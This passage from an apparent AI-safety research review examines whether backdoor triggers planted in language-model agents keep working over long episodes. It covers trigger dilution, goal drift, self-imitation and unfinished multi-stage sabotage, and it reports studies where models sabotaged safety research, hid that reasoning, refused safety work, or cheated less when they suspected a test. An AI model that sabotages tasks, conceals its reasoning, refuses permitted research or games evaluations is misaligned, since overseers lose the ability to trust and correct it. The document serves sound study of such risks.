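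*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied how an assigned role fades. Four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 28-turn conversations. Judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, even though the system prompt describing the role was still in the context.

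Repeating the full description slowed the later decline by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. Full repetition should have restored the role more completely if distance from the instruction were the only problem. However, each repetition applied only to the next reply, and the ratings mostly held steady just after one and fell again later. A new instruction naming the symptoms the model was failing to show worked best, slowing the decline by 87 percent. This suggests that the model was also poor at turning a general description into behavior, or was following the pattern of its own earlier replies.

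The trigger's position in the context may matter as well as its distance. *@skills* (2026), which reviews long-context research, reports the repeated finding that models use the beginning and end of a long text more reliably than the middle. In *BadTemplate* (2026), a trigger word worked better at the start or end of a sentence than in the middle, though the instruction to respond to it was in the chat template, not the weights. A trigger in the system prompt is thus better placed than one in a tool result halfway through an episode, even if compaction removes neither.

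Other results are evidence against dilution, at least at moderate lengths. None of the seven models in Chen's main experiment broke a rule while the rule's full text was in the context. Lu's team built a turn-number trigger that worked just as well when the conversation contained twice as much text. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as the trigger, which added text can't dilute, and the planted behavior appeared in close to 100 percent of triggered cases.

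### Triggers whose parts are too far apart

The evidence on triggers with several parts comes from models with the behavior trained into their weights. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to mislabel a piece of text, such as a film review, if it contained the name "James Bond". They then inserted other words between "James" and "Bond". The table shows how often two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model gave the planted label, one that had learned only that name as a trigger and one that had also learned several similar two-word triggers.

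| Words between the two parts | Trained on one trigger | Trained on several similar triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.8 percent | 88.2 percent |
| 1 | 74.3 percent | 89.1 percent |
| 2 | 50.0 percent | 89.8 percent |
| 3 | 45.1 percent | 87.2 percent |
| 20 | 43.7 percent | 86.4 percent |

The models also gave the wrong label about 20 percent of the time with no trigger, so the planted effect is smaller than these figures suggest. In the model trained on one trigger, the first three words inserted into the name caused almost all the drop, and the next 17 made hardly any difference. With three or more words between "James" and "Bond", the model responded about as often as it did to "James" alone (42.7 percent) or "Bond" alone (40.8 percent), so it seems to have stopped responding to the name as a unit. Dilution would not produce this pattern, because a few extra words barely change the length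 of the prompt.

Training on similar triggers appears to solve the problem, but it also made the trigger less exact. After training, "James" alone produced the planted label 70.9 percent of the time, and "Bond" alone 51.8 percent. Part of the apparent tolerance for distance is probably a stronger response to each half of the trigger. A saboteur trained this way could have both a high start rate in long episodes and a high false firing rate.

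In an earlier study, *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained chat models to refuse a harmless request if one trigger had appeared in the user's first message and another in the second. They concluded that the behavior did not depend on the position of the triggers, which fairly describes one of their tests. When they swapped the two triggers, nine versions of Mistral-7B still refused 70 to 99.6 percent of the time.

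The study's other test of position left the first trigger in place and moved the second from the second user message to the third. The rate was then only 12 to 76 percent, and one version fell from 99.7 percent to 12. Dilution is again an unlikely explanation, because a single extra exchange adds little text. The training examples always had the triggers in the first two messages, and the models may have learned that arrangement as part of the trigger. Training with varied gaps might fix this, but the study did not try it.

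In an agent episode, hundreds of tool calls could separate two parts of a trigger. If the parts arrive in different files, a model trained only on examples with the parts side by side may fail to sabotage the task, even when both are still in the context.

### Triggers inside an agent's working materials

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites and made driving decisions. It introduced triggers into the agents' planning, the material they retrieved from memory, or the results of their tools. For agents built on GPT models, the paper reports that triggers persisted in 44 percent of planning attacks, 78 percent of memory attacks and 60 percent of tool attacks.

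Those percentages are average rates at which the agent showed the intended behavior. They do not measure how long a trigger stayed effective. The triggers also entered while the agent was running, and the GPT models' weights were unchanged, so no sabotage had been implanted in these models beforehand. The averages also hide large differences. The 60 percent for tools, for example, combines one attack that worked about 88 percent of the time with another that worked about 33 percent of the time. Agents built on Claude models had lower averages, at 10, 55 and 23 percent.

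The high rate for memory fits the idea that repetition protects a trigger. Feng and colleagues attribute it to the agent repeatedly retrieving the same material, which puts a fresh copy into the context each time. Each stage had different attacks, though, so the comparison is imperfect. A model can also repeat the trigger itself. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger was a word in the chat model's own answer, and the planted behavior appeared at high rates in all four models tested. A sabotaging model that kept writing its own trigger would always have a recent copy in its context, but an auditor could notice the repeated word.

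### Tested lengths and real episodes

In the programming and model-training tasks that Salle's group used, a single run produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. The evidence about triggers and instructions that remain in the context comes from much shorter texts.

| Study | What had to keep its effect | Where it was | Response trained into the weights? | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
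| Sivapiromrat and colleagues | A two-word trigger | In a short text to classify | Yes | 20 words between the parts |
| Tong and colleagues | Two separate triggers | In users' messages | Yes | Three user messages |
| Xiang | Any difference between two prompts | At the start of the text | No | About 2,000 tokens |
| Chen | Company rules | In messages or memory | No | 5,900 tokens without compaction |
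| Leins and colleagues | A role | In the system prompt | No | 28 turns |
| Gamage | Rules about format | In a file read at turn 2 | No | About 35,000 tokens |

The two studies with trained triggers used the shortest texts. Gamage's test was the longest, at 35,000 tokens, but it used instructions that the models had never been trained to follow. It was also only about a tenth as long as the context that Isabella He's agent built up in five turns.

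Researchers could test these explanations directly by training one saboteur and keeping its trigger in the context while varying the amount of realistic work before a fixed opportunity, for example 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 tokens. If dilution is the cause, the start rate should fall gradually as the text grows. A sudden fall at the first compaction would suggest removal. A fall that depended on the gap between the trigger's parts, regardless of total length, would suggest separation.

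## Behavior that changes over many tool calls

An agent may ignore a trigger that is intact, recent and visible, because its earlier actions make it more likely to keep acting the same way. Unlike dilution and compaction, this drift depends on what the agent has been doing. The evidence comes from agents following instructions in their prompts and from tests of tone, not from models with implanted sabotage.

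### Earlier actions as examples

If a prompt contains several solved problems in one format, a language model will usually solve the next problem in that format. This is called in-context learning. In an agent's transcript, the agent's own earlier actions can serve as the examples.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models copy their own mistakes in this way. Each model had to keep a running total. Its prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, and at every turn the model received a word and added its number to the total. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

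To find out why, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers to control how many were wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from the length of the context. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but wrong answers in the history still reduced their accuracy.

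Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. The models also did not see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn more independently. Self-conditioning may therefore be weak in agents that reason before each tool call.

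How the context presents earlier behavior also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that harmful answers in a model's context led it to answer unrelated questions harmfully when the prompt presented the earlier answers as behavior to continue, but not when it presented them as evidence to consult. The effect varied with the model and the content. An agent's transcript labels earlier tool calls as the agent's own, which is presumably closer to presenting them as behavior to continue.

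### What self-imitation would do to a saboteur

If a planted saboteur imitates itself, a long run of honest work should pull it toward more honest work, and an act of sabotage should pull it toward more sabotage. This is an inference from the experiments on other behavior. A simple formula shows how large the effect could be:

P(sabotage at the next action) = (a + s) / (a + b + s + h)

Here s and h are the numbers of sabotaged and honest actions already in the context. The constants a and b represent how strongly training inclines the model toward sabotage and toward honesty when the trigger is present. Suppose a = 8 and b = 2, and the trigger arrives after the actions listed in the table.

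| Actions already in the context | Chance of sabotage at the next action |
|---|---|
| None | 80 percent |
| 10 honest | 40 percent |
| 90 honest | 8 percent |
| 90 honest, 1 sabotaged | 9 percent |
| 90 honest, 10 sabotaged | 16 percent |

After 90 honest actions, a single act of sabotage barely changes the chance of more sabotage, unless recent actions count for more than old ones, a possibility the formula ignores. With stronger training, such as a = 800 and b = 200, the chance of sabotage would still be 73 percent after 90 honest actions.

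When the trigger is present from the start and every action is an opportunity for sabotage, the formula implies that self-imitation pushes some episodes toward constant sabotage and others toward constant honesty without changing the average. The chance of sabotage at the second action is 82 percent if the first was sabotage and 73 percent if it was honest, but the average over all episodes is still 80 percent. Testers who looked only at the average would miss this effect.

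An agent may be less likely to continue its earlier sabotage than to continue its earlier honest work. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), recent models given transcripts in which an agent had already misbehaved refused to continue the misbehavior far more often than older models did. But none of those models had implanted sabotage, and the training that implants it might override the refusal.

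Testers could check for self-imitation by saving an episode just before the agent missed an opportunity for sabotage, replacing its earlier actions with neutral text of the same length, and rerunning the episode from that point with the trigger in the same place. If the agent then carried out the sabotage, its earlier actions had probably been suppressing the behavior.

### Competing goals in a trading simulation

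Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing three months, the agent received new prices and used tools to buy and sell stocks. The assigned goal and a competing goal, such as maximizing profit, called for different stocks, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

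The main score compared two runs:

drift = (share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure) − (the same share in the test run)

An agent that spent 80 percent of its budget on the assigned goal in the ordinary run and 60 percent in the test run would score 0.2. The team counted negative scores as zero. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per condition.

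In one test, over 30 steps, agents received emails and news stories containing arguments for the competing goal. When the system prompt only stated the assigned goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimize emissions. Stating emphatically that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

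Another test more closely resembles sabotage with a late trigger. The system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means of cutting emissions later, and to switch once the fund met a condition. The agent had to notice that the condition was met and then depart from its recent behavior. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and full runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. All four models drifted more after longer phases, but by very different amounts. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

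The agents were worse at selling the stocks left over from the temporary phase than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. If agents with implanted sabotage behave similarly, sabotage that requires undoing earlier honest work may be less reliable than sabotage that only adds something new.

To test whether length alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower on almost every measure. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these nonsense examples, and the models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most in the original test. The team concluded that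 pattern-matching was the main cause, though it called this test "only suggestive evidence" because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Also, an agent that copies random strings can't trade, which counts as drift. The experiment therefore shows that nonsense examples can disrupt an agent's behavior, but not that the agent would copy a coherent goal from its history.

### Newer models with an older model's history

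In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (March 2026) ran the simulation on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the agent's investments separately at each step, so an agent that recovered could return to a drift score of zero. Over 30 steps of pressure, with ten seeds per model, the newer models showed essentially no drift.

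The same models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Each model received the transcript of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had abandoned its goal, then continued the run for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the system prompt stated that it had to use the whole budget, including stocks it already held. All the models continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, so some results may reflect its peculiarities.

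A planted saboteur would normally be continuing from a history it had produced itself. Menon's team tested this too, by having each model pursue profit for 15 steps, rewriting the system prompt to demand lower emissions, and continuing for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude with reasoning usually did. Of these experiments, this one most resembles a trigger that arrives after a stretch of honest work, and it suggests that the choice of base model could matter a great deal. But nothing in the conversation announced the new goal, so some models may not have noticed it, whereas a trigger in a new tool result would be easier to see. The outside messages also opposed profit before the switch and favored it afterwards.

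The effect of inherited history was weaker in a second environment, where agents prioritized patients in an emergency room queue. Their instructions put insured patients first, while patient deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to put the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o-mini recovered, and after the pressure test only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that having fewer actions to choose from made the goal easier to follow.

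Both studies put the goal in the prompt. A planted saboteur's goal is in its weights, so the agent's history might not displace it as easily.

### Real coding sessions

The simulations lasted tens of steps, whereas real coding sessions can last thousands. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions (32 from Claude Code and 25 from Codex) from 29 donors. They looked for changes in persona, meaning the tone and manner of a model's answers, not a hidden identity.

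The main test used one Claude Code session with 9,643 agent steps and six compactions. At 12 points, the team copied the context, asked the model a question unrelated to the work, and discarded the copy so that no question could affect later ones. The main score came from five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant a typical assistant's answer, such as one denying any personal preferences.

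The same model also answered after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The difference between the two average ratings is the drift gap:

drift gap = rating after filler − rating after the real session

A positive gap means the real session moved the model away from its usual assistant manner. Length can't explain the gap, because the filler was just as long.

Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.00, but at only one point in the session. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

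For four Claude models, the team also measured the gap at eight points in the first 1,500 steps. The table shows five of them.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about ±0.3 to 0.5, so the small rises and falls mean little. But in the three models that changed, most of the change had happened by step 25.

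Ding and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The gap was already present a tenth of the way through the average session and shrank slightly afterwards. Across 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03, within the 0.08 margin the team had set in advance as too small to matter. Compaction did not reliably reset the tone, even though it removed most of the earlier text.

All 23 models in the main test read a session that Claude had produced, so the study did not measure how each would change in response to its own work. Parts of unrelated real sessions, or shuffled parts of the same session, shifted the tone about as much as the original. The models seem to have been responding to real agent work in general rather than to a particular history, which is different from imitating their own earlier choices.

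### Why steady decay is a poor assumption

The coding sessions give little support for assuming that drift grows steadily, which would let testers measure a saboteur's start rate in episodes of 20 and 100 tool calls and extrapolate to 200. A saboteur that changed as early as Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5 did would already have drifted by call 20, and its start rate might then stay level.

*No Reset* (2026) compared agents doing a sequence of tasks in one continuing context with agents starting each task fresh. In the continuing context, agents produced 20 to 60 percent fewer output tokens and took 26 to 51 percent fewer turns. On one of the two benchmarks, the reduction began with the second task, well before the context needed summarizing. The agents also reused scripts they had written earlier, including any shortcuts in them. Scripts that stopped at a fixed number of results succeeded 9.5 percentage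 points less often than scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. Fewer turns could give a saboteur fewer opportunities, and a script written during honest work could affect later work even after the steps that created it had dropped out of the context.

However, some declines continue as episodes get longer. Both goal-drift studies generally found more drift after longer histories. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success on tasks with 2 to 32 interdependent steps and found that the number of steps mattered more than the length of the context. Each doubling of the steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44. At that rate, an agent that succeeded 90 percent of the time at 2 steps would succeed about 61 percent of the time at 32. Padding the context hardly changed the rate of decline, while compressing it increased the decline to 0.69 per doubling.

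Success fell at about the same rate when the model received all the operations in a single prompt, so the decline did not depend on a growing conversation. It looks more like a limit on ability than drift. A saboteur that loses track of a plan with many dependent steps may need a simpler plan rather than a stronger inclination to sabotage.

Testers who vary the trigger's position should therefore include the first few calls. They should also keep the sabotage equally difficult at each position, so they do not mistake a harder task for drift.

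### A change of tone is weak evidence about sabotage

A model that names Python as its favorite language, instead of denying that it has favorites, may still treat a user's code the same way. In the coding-session study, 21 of 22 models showed no gap on simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. The next tool call was more accurate after the real session than after a session from an unrelated task. Ding's team attributes that improvement to useful information about the task, since it nearly vanished when the next call belonged to a different task.

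The size of the change also depended on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed, though, on which models changed more than others. Measuring change with judges' scores is much less reliable than using a script to check whether an agent altered a file.

A model's tone can also diverge from its internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured an axis of internal activity that separates a model's assistant persona from other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed in the assistant range when discussing coding but drifted out of it when discussing therapy or philosophy. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen3-32B's internal activity back toward the assistant end of that axis after a coding session, but its answers did not regain their usual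 tone.

The change of tone was also easy to reverse. A short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences, followed by an example of a terse answer, raised Claude Sonnet 5's average rating from 1.54 to 2.91. Similar messages about unrelated matters, such as unit conversions, raised it to about 2. Planted sabotage might be much harder or much easier to shift, and testers can't infer which from these ratings.

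### Trained and prompted behavior over time

Behavior trained into the weights may drift less than behavior requested in a prompt. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) compared the two by having models play real judges, school board members and councillors in simulated public meetings. Some models had only a detailed prompt describing the person, while others were also fine-tuned on transcripts of that person's speech. A separate classifier tried to identify the intended speaker from each simulated remark.

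The researchers compared the classifier's accuracy on the first and last tenths of each meeting. On average, accuracy changed by 0.128 with prompted models and 0.080 with fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning gave the smaller change in 12 of 18 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, a result at least that favorable to fine-tuning would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. A second measure, how often a remark passed as the intended speaker's, gave mixed results.

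The meetings also provide limited evidence about agents. The models saw only the latest 1,024 tokens of conversation, so the test could not show whether fine-tuning protects behavior against a long visible history. The test concerned the models' manner of speech and included no tools or trigger.

The fine-tuned models often became easier to recognize later in the meeting. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the models' training examples all began with earlier dialogue, which was missing at the start of a simulation. This is a reason to train a planted saboteur on examples in which the trigger follows a long stretch of honest work. The coding transcripts Treutlein's group used come close to this, since they gave the model practice at breaking with an honest history.

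## Sabotage that is started and not finished

A planted saboteur that notices its trigger and starts sabotaging after a long stretch of honest work may still stop partway. In the settings-file example, the agent might change only one of the three values and then go back to its assigned work. A script can show where the agent stopped, but testers have to work out why from the surrounding tool calls or a rerun. Most evidence about why agents stop comes from models with no planted sabotage. The clearest measurement of planted sabotage over several stages comes from a shopping agent and covers only three stages.

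### Why an agent stops midway

| Cause | Typical trace in the transcript | Change to a rerun that should let the sabotage finish |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Repeated failed attempts at the same change, or a mistaken belief that it worked | Do the difficult step for the agent |
| Unexpected result | An error or missing file, then a new plan without the sabotage | Return the result the agent expected |
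| Ordinary debugging | A failed test, a search for the cause, and a fix that removes the damage | Let the test pass |
| Safety training | A refusal, a confession to the user, or a reversal that no error prompted | None that isolates this cause |
| Suspicion of a test | Remarks about being tested, or no trace at all | Make the environment more realistic |
| End of the episode | Sabotage still advancing at the last tool call | Raise the limit on time or steps |

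Agents leave some sabotage unfinished because they don't finish the task itself. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that current models can't do every research task on their own. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly et al., April 2026) reported that all four Claude models tested sometimes only partly completed their assignments, although none sabotaged them unprompted.

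Testers can measure this limit by openly assigning the harmless edits as an ordinary task. Suppose the saboteur gets this task without its trigger and changes all three values in 60 of 100 episodes. If it also finishes about 60 percent of the sabotage it starts, the main problem is probably skill. Testers should also give the base model the same task, because a large gap between the two models' results would suggest that the planting damaged the saboteur's abilities.

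An unexpected result can derail any agent, even one with no sabotage planted in it. *Chain-of-Trigger* tested AgentEvol-7B, a small model already trained to shop in a simulated online store. Without any planted sabotage, the model scored 0.80 out of 1 on ordinary purchases, but it scored zero when the researchers replaced the store's first response with an empty one. Further training on ordinary shopping examples raised the score with the empty response to 0.55, so practice can help an agent recover. A saboteur trained only on examples in which every step goes smoothly may lack that practice.

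An agent can undo its own sabotage while debugging, without having decided against it. If one of the altered settings makes a test fail, a competent coding agent will read the error, trace it to the settings file and restore the value. The agent may not connect the fault with its own earlier action, especially if compaction has removed that action from its context. There are no good figures on how often this happens, but it should be fairly easy to recognize in the transcript. The repair follows a failed test and usually fixes only what caused the failure. An agent that had decided against the sabotage would have no reason to leave the other two values wrong.

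When an episode runs out of time, nobody knows whether the agent would have finished the sabotage. Suppose that out of 100 started attempts, 60 finish, 20 stop and 20 are still advancing when the episode reaches its limit. The share finished is 60 percent, but with unlimited time it could have been from 60 to 80 percent. Testers looking for the cause of abandonment should report the 20 attempts that ran out of time separately. They should also check whether the agent ended the episode itself by declaring its assigned task complete, since a higher limit would not help then.

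### How small losses add up

Sabotage with many stages can fail often even if each stage is quite reliable. If cᵢ is the probability of completing stage i, given that the agent completed all the earlier ones, then over k stages:

P(finish) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ

The table shows the result when every stage has the same probability.

| Success at each stage | 3 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
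| 90 percent | 73 percent | 35 percent | 12 percent |
| 95 percent | 86 percent | 60 percent | 36 percent |
| 99 percent | 97 percent | 90 percent | 82 percent |

An agent would need to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time at each stage to finish 90 percent of 20-stage attempts. That rate is hard to verify, because a stage that never failed in 100 trials could still have a true success rate of only 97 percent. If all 20 stages had that lower rate, the agent would finish 54 percent of the attempts it started.

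The formula allows the stages to depend on one another, but the table assumes that the risk of stopping is the same at every stage, which may not be true. Suppose the agent drops the sabotage after the first stage in 5 percent of episodes and finishes it in all the others. The share finished is then 95 percent whether the plan has three stages or 20. Testers can check whether the risk is constant by recording the stage at which each attempt ends. If most unfinished attempts end early, adding stages will lower the completion rate by less than the table implies.

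Retries can also make an agent more likely to finish. If an agent fails 5 percent of the time at each stage but can try once more with the same chance of success, its success rate per stage rises to 99.75 percent, and it finishes 95 percent of 20-stage attempts. A second try helps with a mistyped command or a temporary error. It doesn't help an agent that is no longer disposed to continue, and it doesn't much help one that lacks the skill, because the second attempt will probably fail for the same reason.

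### Three stages in a shopping task

*Chain-of-Trigger* measured planted sabotage separately at each of three stages. Its agents were supposed to buy what a customer had asked for, and the sabotage was to buy the most expensive item instead. The customer's request contained the first trigger, and each sabotaging action led to a page containing the next, so the agent received a new trigger at every stage.

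The test set had 393 trajectories. The table shows how often each text model took the sabotaging action when all the cues up to that point were present.

| Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| AgentEvol-7B | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99 percent | 98 percent | 95 percent |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 percent | 95 percent | 100 percent |

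If each rate applies to attempts that had already reached that stage, Llama would finish about 92 percent of its attempts. Over twenty stages with the same average reliability, it would finish 58 percent. Results from three stages can't show whether later ones would be as reliable, and Llama's rate was falling.

The models almost never sabotaged the purchase when part of the chain was missing. For the text models, the highest rate was 4 percent, when AgentLM-7B saw the third cue without the other two. The researchers had trained the agents to back out if an expected cue did not appear. This keeps the false firing rate low, but it also means that one changed page in the store would end the sabotage. A tester who saw only the transcript could mistake this trained response for a change of mind.

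An agent can also abandon an attempt at sabotage without recovering properly. When Llama had seen the first and third cues but not the second, it never took the sabotaging action, but it backed out as trained only 57 percent of the time.

*Chain-of-Trigger* reports conflicting results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-reading model. Its summary table lists the model's rate at the third stage as 1.00, but a more detailed table lists 0.75. The summary row is identical to the one for AgentLM-7B, which suggests a copying error. The estimated completion rate is 100 percent with the summary figures and about 74 percent with the detailed ones. If the lower figure is right, nearly all the loss happened at the last stage, and a test of only the first two stages would have missed it.

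These agents also needed little skill to carry out the sabotage. After it was planted, Llama scored only 0.03 on ordinary purchases and Qwen3-8B 0.10, but both took the sabotaging actions at least 95 percent of the time. Buying the most expensive item was evidently much easier for them than finding what a customer wanted. The high rates are good evidence that a model can learn to respond to a chain of cues, but weak evidence about sabotage that requires the agent to solve new problems or to remember a plan without a fresh cue at each step.

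### Handing half-finished sabotage to ordinary models

Recent models without implanted sabotage rarely continue sabotage that has already begun. Kirk's team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested this with four Claude models in simulated jobs as research agents at an AI company. A separate model produced realistic trajectories in which an agent reasoned about sabotaging safety research and began to do so. The team cut these trajectories at various points and presented each one to the tested model as its own task history. They checked whether the model corrected and disclosed the earlier problems or actively continued the sabotage.

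UK AISI reports these rates of active continuation:

| Model | Continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 percent |

These rates come from models with no implanted sabotage, so they do not measure how often an implanted saboteur would stop partway. An ordinary model that is partway through sabotage usually stops. Implanting sabotage has to overcome this tendency, and a saboteur built on that model may keep some of it.

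The log-odds formula used earlier for perfect test scores gives a rough estimate of the training needed. Raising continuation to 95 percent would mean increasing the log-odds by about 5.5 for Mythos Preview, which starts at 7 percent, and by about 6.4 for Opus 4.6, which starts at 3 percent. On this scale, Mythos Preview would be only slightly easier to turn into a reliable saboteur, even though it continued more than twice as often. The calculation can't be done for Opus 4.7, because its observed rate of zero isn't enough to estimate how far its true rate is below the others.

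Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. When the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match its visible output in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For instance, it would reason about sabotage but present its work as benign. Researchers studying abandonment therefore need to confirm fixes in the files, because an agent's statement that it has fixed a problem isn't enough.

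Safety training can also end sabotage by making the model refuse the whole task. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier round of this work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. A model that refused partway through would leave its sabotage unfinished, but might be refusing for unrelated reasons. Running the same task without the trigger would show how often the model refuses anyway. Refusals were close to zero for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in the April 2026 test, so this problem depends heavily on the base model.

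### Whose sabotage is it?

A model might refuse to continue sabotage because it disapproves, or because the earlier actions don't look like its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* studied this with trivial preferences, such as choosing between indie games and blockbusters. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered consistently. They then inserted an earlier reply giving the opposite answer, asked the model for a final choice, and afterwards asked whether any of its replies had been inserted.

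In 28 percent of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but identified the inserted reply as its own. It recognized the insertion and went along with it anyway in only 4 percent. Models can therefore drop an inserted course of action without any sign of noticing the insertion, and the transcript would look like a simple change of mind.

When asked about inserted history that contained serious misbehavior by an agent, Opus 4.5 disowned it 88 percent of the time. The researchers had no comparable misbehavior that the model had really produced, so they could not tell how much of this was recognition that the history was inserted and how much was a tendency to disown anything bad. Kirk and colleagues found little awareness of inserted history in their four models, perhaps because the team had worked hard to make the trajectories realistic.

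Testers who want to know why a planted saboteur stops partway should therefore let it begin the sabotage itself and save the episode at that point. If they write the first half for it, they may instead measure its resistance to continuing text it didn't write. The experiments on inherited goals and self-imitation suggest that the saboteur's own history could make it more likely to continue, but the continuation test can't show whether it does.

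### Suspicion of being tested

An agent may also stop because it thinks the situation is a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the institute's earlier case study, the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 percent. The Mythos figure is much higher, but it comes from a different test, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely.

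*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional. Researchers often build planted models on open Chinese ones such as Qwen and Kimi, so they can't assume that a base model will treat a simulated workplace as real.

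When 96 percent of episodes contain a remark about testing, finding one in an abandoned episode is almost no evidence of why the agent stopped. If suspicion had no effect on behavior, such remarks would still appear in about 96 percent of both abandoned and completed episodes. Testers need to change how suspicious the model is and see whether its behavior changes too.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with cheating rather than planted sabotage. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one test environment. With a line at the start of the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative,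 and it covers a single environment that was already an obvious trap. Still, a fall from 34 to 7 percent would ruin most measurements of a saboteur's completion rate, and two versions of the same model reacted very differently.

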